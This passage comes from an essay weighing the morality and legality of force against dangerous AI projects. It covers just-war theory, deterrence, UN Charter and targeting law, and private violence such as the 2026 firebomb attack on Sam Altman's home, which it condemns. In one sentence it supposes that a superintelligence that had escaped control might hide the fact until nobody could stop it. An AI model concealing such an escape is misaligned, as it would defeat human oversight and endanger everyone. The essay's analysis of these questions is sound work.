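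Governments also tend to judge their own wars just. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, mainly about AI, in which he called just-war theory "outdated" because people had so often used it to justify any kind of war. According to AFP's *Pope calls idea of 'just war' put forward by US 'outdated'* (2026), he kept an exception for self-defence "in the strictest sense". *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (Giangrave, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked him in June about Vice President JD Vance's use of the theory to defend the war with Iran, Leo answered, "There is no just war there."

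### Rules that any state could use

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer rejects preventive war but allows first strikes against a "sufficient threat". He considers a threat sufficient when the enemy clearly intends to do harm, its preparations make that intention dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed an international waterway to Israeli ships, and its president had said that if war came the goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not plan to attack first. But Israel relied on reservists, whom it could not keep mobilised for long, so waiting would have left it open to attack at any time.

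In a preventive war the danger is still "prospective and imaginary", and the attacker kills soldiers who were doing nothing wrong. A government that openly wanted AI to subjugate its neighbours might meet all three of Walzer's conditions, but a company trying to build a useful product would not meet the first, a manifest intent to injure, however dangerous the product was.

Walzer also says that the preparations typical of an arms race are not a threat unless they break an agreed limit. A ban on large training runs would therefore strengthen the moral case for using force against a member that cheated. It would strengthen that case much less against a country that had never joined, which is the kind of country Yudkowsky discussed when he wrote about airstrikes.

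In *Preventive War*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2004) considers what would happen if every state adopted the same rule about when to attack. The simplest version would let a state attack whenever fighting now is better than waiting. Luban objects that this would have let either superpower attack the other during the Cold War, and would let India and Pakistan attack each other today. The rule would also create new threats, because two rivals who may each attack on a guess about the other's plans have more reason to strike first. Honest leaders would often guess wrong, and after a preventive war nobody could find out whether the threat had been real.

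Luban makes an exception for preventive war against a state whose militarism, violent ideology, record of aggression and growing arsenal make it very likely to attack, but only the probable victim may use this exception. In reply, the philosopher Henry Shue (2005) complained that this largely defended the Bush administration's policy. But Luban denied that the exception covered the American invasion of Iraq, because Iraq's likely victims were Iran and Israel.

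Luban measures imminence by probability instead of time, and suggests 80% as a possible threshold. He does not allow a government to reach that threshold by adding up small risks over many years. A 10% annual chance of attack adds up to more than 80% in just over 15 years, but he thinks calling such an attack imminent would make the word meaningless.

Most arguments for striking a data centre would fall outside this exception, because a 10% chance of extinction is well below 80% and the danger may not involve hostile intent. Luban argues that if the source of a deadly harm made no difference, a state that knowingly released large amounts of greenhouse gas would become a legitimate target, and he thinks a doctrine with that result permits too much. A reckless AI project is more like that state than like an army preparing to invade.

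He also rejects preventive war to protect a country's prosperity. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor partly because it feared that the US Navy could cut off its imports, so a rule that allowed preventive war against economic threats would have justified the attack. Bombing a rival's AGI project to preserve an economic lead would be hard to defend without also defending Japan's attack.

### Killing people who have done no wrong

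Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, thinks the central difficulty with preventive war is whom it kills. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, he imagines a five-year-old boy whose genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. Many people would reluctantly accept locking the boy away. But he has done nothing to deserve it, so confining him would wrong him even if it was justified, and society would owe him compensation.

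In another of McMahan's cases, you are about to become paralysed, and an enemy has written detailed plans to kill you while you are helpless. The police do not believe you and you have nowhere to go. McMahan thinks it is morally permissible to kill the enemy first. By making the plans, the enemy has become "liable" to attack, meaning he has lost his right not to be attacked if nothing else will stop him and the force is proportionate.

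A preventive war would mostly kill people who are more like the boy. The leaders who plan aggression are rarely the targets, and soldiers on their bases may know nothing of the plans. In a later essay, *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan argues that even these soldiers bear some liability, because people who choose to join an army accept a risk that it will order them to fight unjustly. He compares them to a careful driver whose car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. She chose to drive knowing that it carried a small risk of killing someone, so if one of the two must die, he thinks the pedestrian may kill her in self-defence.

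The driver is a closer parallel to an AI developer than the boy or the plotter. Developers who continue a project they believe has a 10% chance of killing everyone impose a far larger risk than a driver does. They might have little ground to complain if a government destroyed their equipment. Killing them would be much harder to justify, because it would have to be necessary, and governments have many other ways to stop a company's work.

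A strike would also endanger cleaners, security guards and neighbours who have imposed no such risk on anyone. If the attacker had to destroy air defences first, it would deliberately kill soldiers whose only connection to the AI project was guarding the country's airspace.

McMahan calls Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor a very strong case of legitimate prevention, partly because he believed it caused no casualties. But the raid killed eleven people, so it still raises the problem of killing people who have done no wrong.

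He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but hardly ever in practice, because governments cannot predict each other well enough. He suggests checking last year's newspapers to see how many forecasts about states came true. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, also accepts that some preventive wars are moral and argues that the real problem is how little governments can know.

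### If waiting could mean extinction

A state that waits for clear evidence of an ordinary attack can usually still defend itself or get help from other states. That might not be possible with superintelligence, because a system that had escaped control might hide the fact until nobody could stop it. If everyone died, no one could learn from the mistake. Requiring an attack to be imminent before using force may therefore mean waiting until defence is impossible.

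McMahan's own principles allow this reply. He thinks it can be permissible to kill people who are not liable if this prevents a much greater evil. Because the deaths in a preventive war are nearly certain and the harm it would prevent is speculative, he argues that only "near-apocalyptic" harms would be large enough. He takes this as a reason to think preventive war is seldom if ever justified, but human extinction would certainly be large enough.

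Suppose a strike would kill 100 people and reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save an expected 8,200 lives. Because extinction would kill so many people, even a tiny reduction in its probability can outweigh the deaths at the site, though a small added risk of nuclear war could still cancel the gain, as in the break-even calculation.

The reply also applies beyond AI. Nuclear arsenals have threatened near-apocalyptic harm since the 1950s, so either superpower could have argued that waiting might be fatal and defended a surprise attack that it expected to succeed. Walzer lets a community break some ordinary rules of war in a "supreme emergency", but only if the disaster is imminent as well as extreme. Requiring imminence prevents everyone from claiming this permission all the time.

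A possible compromise would let a government use force at the last good chance to prevent the disaster, if it has strong evidence. This would answer the objection about waiting. But nobody knows when the last chance to stop superintelligence would be, and because AI improves gradually, a frightened government could believe for years that the last chance had come. The possibility of extinction is a good reason not to require an imminent attack, but a government would still need evidence that the targeted project was dangerous and that a strike would stop it.

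### An institution to make the decision

If governments can't be trusted to judge threats alone, an institution might judge for them. After the invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed one in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A government that wanted to attack would first have to make a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. It would also have to agree to an impartial review after the attack.

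The review would check whether the government had told the truth and whether the force was proportionate. It could lead to sanctions against the attacker or, if the threat had been real, against states that had opposed action. If the Council blocked the attack, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states with its own review procedures.

The review would suit AI less well than it would have suited Iraq, where investigators could search the country after the invasion. Bombing a data centre could destroy the evidence, and even if a half-trained model survived, investigators might not be able to tell whether the finished one would have escaped control. The penalty for wrongly opposing an attack could not be imposed if the mistake led to human extinction.

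The requirement to present evidence beforehand is more useful for AI, since other governments could challenge a weak case before anyone died, but it might give the target time to hide its work. China would be unlikely to accept the judgement of a coalition of democracies, just as the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto under the Baruch Plan.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Supporters of the MIRI draft treaty hope nobody will need to carry out its threat of force. Even if a strike would be wrong, threatening one might seem harmless as long as the threat works.

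In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka examines this problem for nuclear weapons. He starts from the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. A man who means to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is a bad man, even if the insult never comes. Anthony Kenny and other philosophers used this principle to condemn nuclear deterrence because deterrence involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people.

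Kavka thinks the principle fails in one unusual kind of situation. A country can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people, since its enemy would see through a bluff. The intention is very likely to work, and the retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong. Kavka concludes that the country would be right to form the intention even though acting on it would be wrong. The intention does good by deterring the enemy, and if it succeeds, nobody acts on it.

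His second paradox is that rational and morally good leaders could not form this intention, because they would know they had decisive reasons not to retaliate. To form it, they would first have to become less good or less rational. The third paradox is that it might therefore be right for good people to corrupt themselves. A government might get much the same effect by handing the decision to someone more ruthless or to an automatic system, but that would make retaliation more likely if deterrence failed.

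The US Catholic bishops tried to avoid the first paradox by judging the possession of nuclear weapons separately from the intent to use them. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* describes their position before 1983. They held that the declared intent to use strategic nuclear weapons was wrong, but they would tolerate possession as a lesser evil while negotiations moved towards abolishing nuclear weapons. If hope for negotiations disappeared, they expected the Church to condemn possession too.

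In May 1983 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted the pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* by 238 votes to 9. According to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*, the letter's main argument is that no goal can justify the indiscriminate killing that nuclear war would bring. The bishops still accepted deterrence on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament, but rejected any intention to kill civilians as part of it. This makes deterrence harder, because an enemy that believes its civilians won't be targeted has less to fear. But uncertainty about what a country with nuclear weapons would do after an attack may be enough to deter the enemy.

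Walzer accepted deterrence more openly. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* quotes his view that "we threaten to do evil in order not to do it". The Vatican has since moved toward rejecting deterrence. Pope Francis called it immoral to possess nuclear weapons for deterrence, according to the National Catholic Reporter, and Newsday (2025) reports that Pope Leo has criticised the "irrationality" of nuclear deterrence.

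Nuclear retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack, but an airstrike on a data centre might still stop a dangerous project after the threat of a strike has failed. If the strike would then be justified, threatening it raises no paradox.

The paradox returns if the owner would retaliate with nuclear weapons and the strike would do more harm than good. The coalition's leaders would then have good reason to back down, and an owner that knew this would have less reason to comply. The coalition could make its threat more believable by binding itself to attack, but that would also make a wrongful war more likely.

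Kavka's defence applies only to threats that are very likely to succeed. The philosopher David Lewis, replying to him in *Devil's Bargains*, adds that a deterrent intention can be wrong because it is too risky or unlikely to work. If a coalition enforcing an AI ban had to threaten ten countries over the years, and each threat had a 95% chance of success, the chance that at least one failed would be about 40%. After a failure, the coalition would have to attack or back down. A government should therefore not sign a treaty that permits attacks unless it is prepared to see at least one carried out. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he thinks that threatening harm is morally close to doing it.

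### The UN Charter and the Caroline test

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be. The law on threats therefore resembles the Wrongful Intentions Principle more than Kavka's exception to it.

The UN Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. Article 51 allows states to defend themselves, or each other, "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers read this literally. Others think states may also act against an imminent attack, and usually cite a dispute over an American steamboat, the *Caroline*.

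In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into New York State and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

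An attack on a training run would almost certainly fail this test. A run that lasts months leaves time to deliberate, and its completion is not an armed attack. The MIRI draft treaty invokes Article 51 anyway, so its supporters would have to persuade other states that building superintelligence is a kind of attack, or that the law should change. McMahan is willing to defend some preventive attacks morally, but he treats the illegality of preventive war as uncontroversial. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel after the Osirak raid, with the United States voting in favour.

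The court's 1996 opinion offers little support for attacking a country that has not attacked anyone. Supporters of preventive force might point to the part where the judges could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would always be illegal when a state's survival was at stake, but the judges were considering an extreme case of self-defence.

The second exception is force authorised by the Security Council. Under Article 39, the Council can act against a "threat to the peace", which need not be an attack or even a breach of the law. Lango argues in *Preventive Wars and Just War Principles* that any state's possession of weapons of mass destruction, or its attempt to acquire them, is such a threat. The Council could also declare a dangerous AI project a threat to the peace and authorise force well before the danger was imminent.

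UN Security Council authorization is the clearest legal route to a preventive strike, but the United States and China could each veto a strike against themselves, and any of the five permanent members could veto one against a country it wanted to protect.

### Whether a treaty can authorise force

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A country that stayed out of an AI ban would not break the ban by building a large data centre, and the members could not give themselves a right to bomb the data centre by writing that right into their agreement. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

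Members of an AI treaty differ from non-members because they can consent in advance to measures on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent is still valid if the government objects at the time of the intervention. A state could also withdraw from an AI treaty before starting a forbidden project, as North Korea left the NPT before testing a bomb.

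The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state agreed to it because of a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter. If the coalition threatened to bomb a country's data centres unless it signed, the country could later argue that the treaty was void. Trade restrictions and refusals to sell chips would probably not void the treaty, so they are legally safer ways to persuade a country to join.

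A permission to attack non-members could still matter politically, because it would show that the signatories were unlikely to condemn or punish a strike. If nearly every country signed, the law itself might begin to change, though a few holdouts with powerful allies could resist this for a long time.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once a war begins, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, whoever started it. Under these rules, a data centre can be a lawful target even if the war is illegal, and having a good reason for war does not make every target lawful.

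Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains the two-part test for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that runs targeting software or stores military intelligence could meet both conditions, while one that stores the personnel records of park rangers would not. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

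These conditions are poorly suited to fears about superintelligence. If a company is training a system that might kill everyone, but its country's armed forces have no plans to use it, the data centre is a civilian object because it contributes nothing to military action. An ordinary cloud centre that helps an army choose targets would be a lawful target, although it poses no threat to humanity.

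The result may change if the armed forces plan to use the finished system, but that use must be close to certain, and the advantage from preventing it cannot be speculative. A site does not qualify just because it trained a military model in the past. An attacker could more easily meet the test by showing that the site was already doing military work, even if that work was not the real reason for the attack.

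Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a single military objective, so damage to civilian servers inside it does not count when they weigh whether an attack is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks this damage does count. On either view, an attacker has to consider harm to people in and near the building, and deaths or injuries caused by the loss of services. A fire in one French data centre in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

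UNIDIR says that backups do not affect whether destroying a data centre offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that backups do not automatically protect the building, but notes that they reduce the advantage, which makes it harder to justify much civilian harm. The same would apply to an AI developer with a saved copy of its model.

The engineers who work in data centres are civilians, and an attacker may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR does not settle whether running a data centre that also serves the armed forces could count as taking a direct part. It also points out that a country's military computing may be in neutral states, so an enemy trying to cut it off might spread the war to them. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues more broadly that data centres should not be lawful targets at all.

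Cyber sabotage might avoid killing anyone, but governments disagree about whether it counts as an attack. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) describes a broad interpretation that protects essential civilian data and treats an operation as an attack if it stops a system working. Under a narrower interpretation, an attack must cause physical damage, so a state at war could disable a civilian AI cluster without breaking the ban on attacking civilian objects. These rules do not apply in peacetime, but the sabotage could still violate the other country's sovereignty.

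## Violence by individuals who fear a technology

Moral and legal arguments about preventive force usually assume that a government is deciding whether to attack, but some critics think public talk of airstrikes may also encourage individuals to use violence. Yudkowsky asked governments to be willing to bomb data centres and did not ask anyone to attack a company or its staff. The critics worry that a listener who believes everyone is about to die may not care about this difference.

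### The machine-breakers and Kaczynski

In 1811 stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began breaking the knitting frames of employers who used them to make cheap, shoddy goods. They claimed to follow a fictitious General Ludd and became known as Luddites. The movement spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire, and continued intermittently until 1816. Many Luddites worked with machines themselves, but they objected to machines that threatened their livelihoods by lowering wages or replacing skilled workers.

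The Luddites mostly attacked property, but in April 1812 a group in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 troops, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Some employers raised wages for a while, but the machines spread anyway. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot", because an employer could end them by paying more. No single employer can meet the demands of someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

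Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign from 1978 to 1995. In his 1995 manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he argued that industrial technology was destroying human freedom and that a revolution should bring the system down. He gave publicity as the reason for the murders, writing that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression. He admitted that the system's collapse would cause great suffering, but thought a later collapse would be worse. Advocates of preventive war reason similarly when they prefer a smaller war now to a larger one later.

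The *Washington Post* published Kaczynski's manifesto after he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper printed it. His brother recognised the ideas and alerted the FBI, which arrested him in 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023. The murders brought the manifesto many readers but did not lead to the revolution it called for.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

An attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and set fire to an outside gate, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

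Federal prosecutors charged him on 13 April with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US Attorney's Office alleges that he came to San Francisco to kill the chief executive, carrying a document in which he admitted the attempt and called for killing other AI executives and investors. The US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that its purpose was to change public policy.

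California charged him separately, and on 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. A judge then set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

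In his writings, the suspect gave fear of AI as his motive. According to the federal complaint, he wrote of "our impending extinction" and said he acted himself because he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to commit crimes.

In late January, less than three months before the attack, he gave an interview to Longview Investigations. According to Newswav's *Sam Altman suspect called for ‘Luigi’ing some tech CEOs’ months before attack*, he said that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" before even thinking about violence. This is the last-resort test from just-war theory, with one person deciding when it has been met.

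### The responses

AI safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

He had used PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages in about two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. The group says he had no role in the organisation, but Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* says he held six "community roles". Both may be true, because a "role" on Discord is a label on a user's account and need not involve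 any work or authority.

PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can count the people whom such groups have talked out of violence. If the charges are true, contact with a peaceful group did not prevent an attack in this case.

Others blamed the warnings about extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said of such ideas that "they do have consequences", according to NonZero Newsletter. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm, read some of the suspect's Discord posts and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. OpenAI has a commercial interest in discrediting people who want to stop its work, though that doesn't make Lehane wrong. His criticism also applies to OpenAI itself, since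 Altman signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Was the TIME article violent rhetoric?

A few days after the attack, the podcast host Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at around 50%, debated the question with John Alioto, an AI engineer. In his introduction to the debate, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira attributed to Alioto the view that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that "helped create this moment". Alioto was more careful in the debate itself, saying that people were likely to misinterpret violent language and now had, but that Yudkowsky was not responsible for the crime. These positions are compatible, because words can contribute to an act without making the speaker guilty of it.

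Alioto argued that asking governments to be willing to carry out an airstrike on a data centre is a call for violence, even if the strike would be legal and justified, because an airstrike is violence and people work in data centres. Shapira replied that the proposal was a treaty and the airstrike was only its enforcement. He thought the most likely outcome was that all the leading AI powers would sign, nobody would dare to cheat, and nobody would bomb anything. He compared the policy to letting guards shoot a man who is about to blow up the Hoover Dam. Alioto accepted that such a policy might be justified but said that stating it was still violent rhetoric. His definition therefore also covers much ordinary talk about policing and defence.

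His better objection was that the article does not describe ordinary law enforcement. It allows strikes on countries that never joined the treaty, including allies, and doesn't require the coalition to decide together. Shapira partly conceded this, saying that if only the United States and China had signed and they then bombed France or Russia, one could call the attack "internationally lawless". The comparison with ordinary law therefore works well for a member that cheats, but not for a country that never joined.

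Alioto would have accepted the article if it had asked for "sufficient enforcement" or a "strong deterrent", even though he would have understood either phrase to include military action. Shapira thought such language would let governments agree to penalties that were too weak, such as sanctions of $1 billion a year, which a country might gladly pay for superintelligence. Yudkowsky also favors explicit wording because he thinks wars can start when countries are vague about what they will fight over. Softer wording might therefore reduce the risk of a disturbed reader misunderstanding the article while increasing the risk that a foreign government misunderstands it.

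Yudkowsky has accepted that some of his wording was careless. Before the TIME article, he had publicly imagined a future treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. According to a reader's comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he later wrote that he did not endorse this as a policy and apologised for the phrasing.

### Lawful force and private violence

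Yudkowsky (2026) wrote that essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after the attack. He does not deny that a treaty relies on force, but he says lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government that knows which data centres are forbidden can avoid an attack by not building them, but an executive has no such protection from strangers who each have their own idea of what deserves punishment. He adds that most people feel less endangered by calls for a law than by calls for street violence.

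He also argues that private violence would fail. As the podcast Askwho Casts AI summarises it, stopping one company, one researcher or even one country's data centres would leave everyone else free to continue, so only a worldwide treaty on the hardware could work. In effect, he puts *s*, the chance that force works, close to zero when an individual uses it.

That may not restrain someone who thinks only about expected deaths, since even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would save 8,200 lives in expectation. But the attack could also discredit the cause and make a treaty that would have prevented extinction less likely. If the chance of such a treaty fell by even one in 100,000, the expected loss would be 82,000 lives. Nobody can estimate either chance that precisely, so the calculation doesn't support violence.

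A commenter on the essay cites a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reading about peaceful protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Reading about violent protest changed support by −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.12. These experiments suggest that violent protest doesn't gain the support that peaceful protest does, but they don't establish that it reduces support. Attempted murder would probably repel people more than a riot would.

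Other commenters were unconvinced. One replied that the experiments do not capture the effects of intimidation, and that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Another pointed to the American and Russian revolutions, but those were struggles for control of a state, not attempts to frighten an industry that operates in many countries.

Alioto's own example of peaceful success was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who campaigned against nuclear weapons. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Sagan may have helped reduce the number, but the end of the Cold War and treaties between the superpowers did much more.

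The argument that violence fails also gives no reason for restraint to a person who believes it would work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". When critics asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism that worked, he said no and pointed to an older essay in which he argued that people should keep rules such as the one against murder even when they seem to have a good reason to break them, because people are too good at inventing such reasons. Officials can deceive themselves in the same way, so the argument also counts against a government that bombs a data centre on its own judgement, although a government has advisers, courts and allies who may object first.

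The number of people who must agree to an attack also matters, because private violence needs only one person to be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people believe AI will kill everyone, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that violence is justified. If each can act alone, the chance that at least one will attack is more than 99.99%. If an attack instead needed five votes on a council of nine, and each member independently had the same 1% chance of error, the chance of a wrongful attack would be about one in 80 million. Real officials read the same intelligence and make the same errors, as they did over Iraq in 2003, so a real council would be much less safe than that, though an attack would still need five members to be wrong.

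The sharpest criticism of Yudkowsky's distinction is that it relies too much on the state. A commenter on his essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but observed that governments also use force capriciously. The commenter argued that Parliament's use of force in the English Civil War was legitimate because the king had broken the rules, not because Parliament was part of the state. Another commenter asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act". According to Shapira, the writer Sarah Haider makes the related argument that people who expect doom ought to condone violence if they mean what they say.

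Haider's conclusion does not follow, because a person can believe in a great danger without believing that a private attack would reduce it. It is more troubling as a prediction about a few listeners, because someone who has lost hope in governments may think that obeying a rule about lawful force means doing nothing while everyone dies.

### What one attack can show about cause

The suspect named Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy as the people whose arguments drew him in. This is good evidence that warnings about AI influenced his beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the sentence about airstrikes influenced his alleged actions. The quotations that prosecutors and reporters have highlighted are about extinction, not treaties or data centres.

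Other influences are easy to find. The Newswav headline about "Luigi'ing" tech executives refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of murdering a health-insurance executive in 2024. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that the suspect called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord. The name comes from a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. The suspect's lawyers say he was psychotic, and someone with psychosis may seek out frightening ideas as well as be harmed by them.

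Counting attacks doesn't settle the matter either. If there was one such attack in the three years after the TIME article, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in such a period is about 0.03 to 5.6. AI companies and their leaders also became far more famous in those years, which could have attracted violence regardless of what Yudkowsky wrote. Investigators study what an accused attacker read, but not the many people who read the same article and hurt nobody.

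Alioto's milder wording would have helped if the airstrike sentence led to the violence. If the cause was the belief in extinction, the change in wording would have made little difference, and preventing the violence would have required people who think the danger is real to stop saying so.
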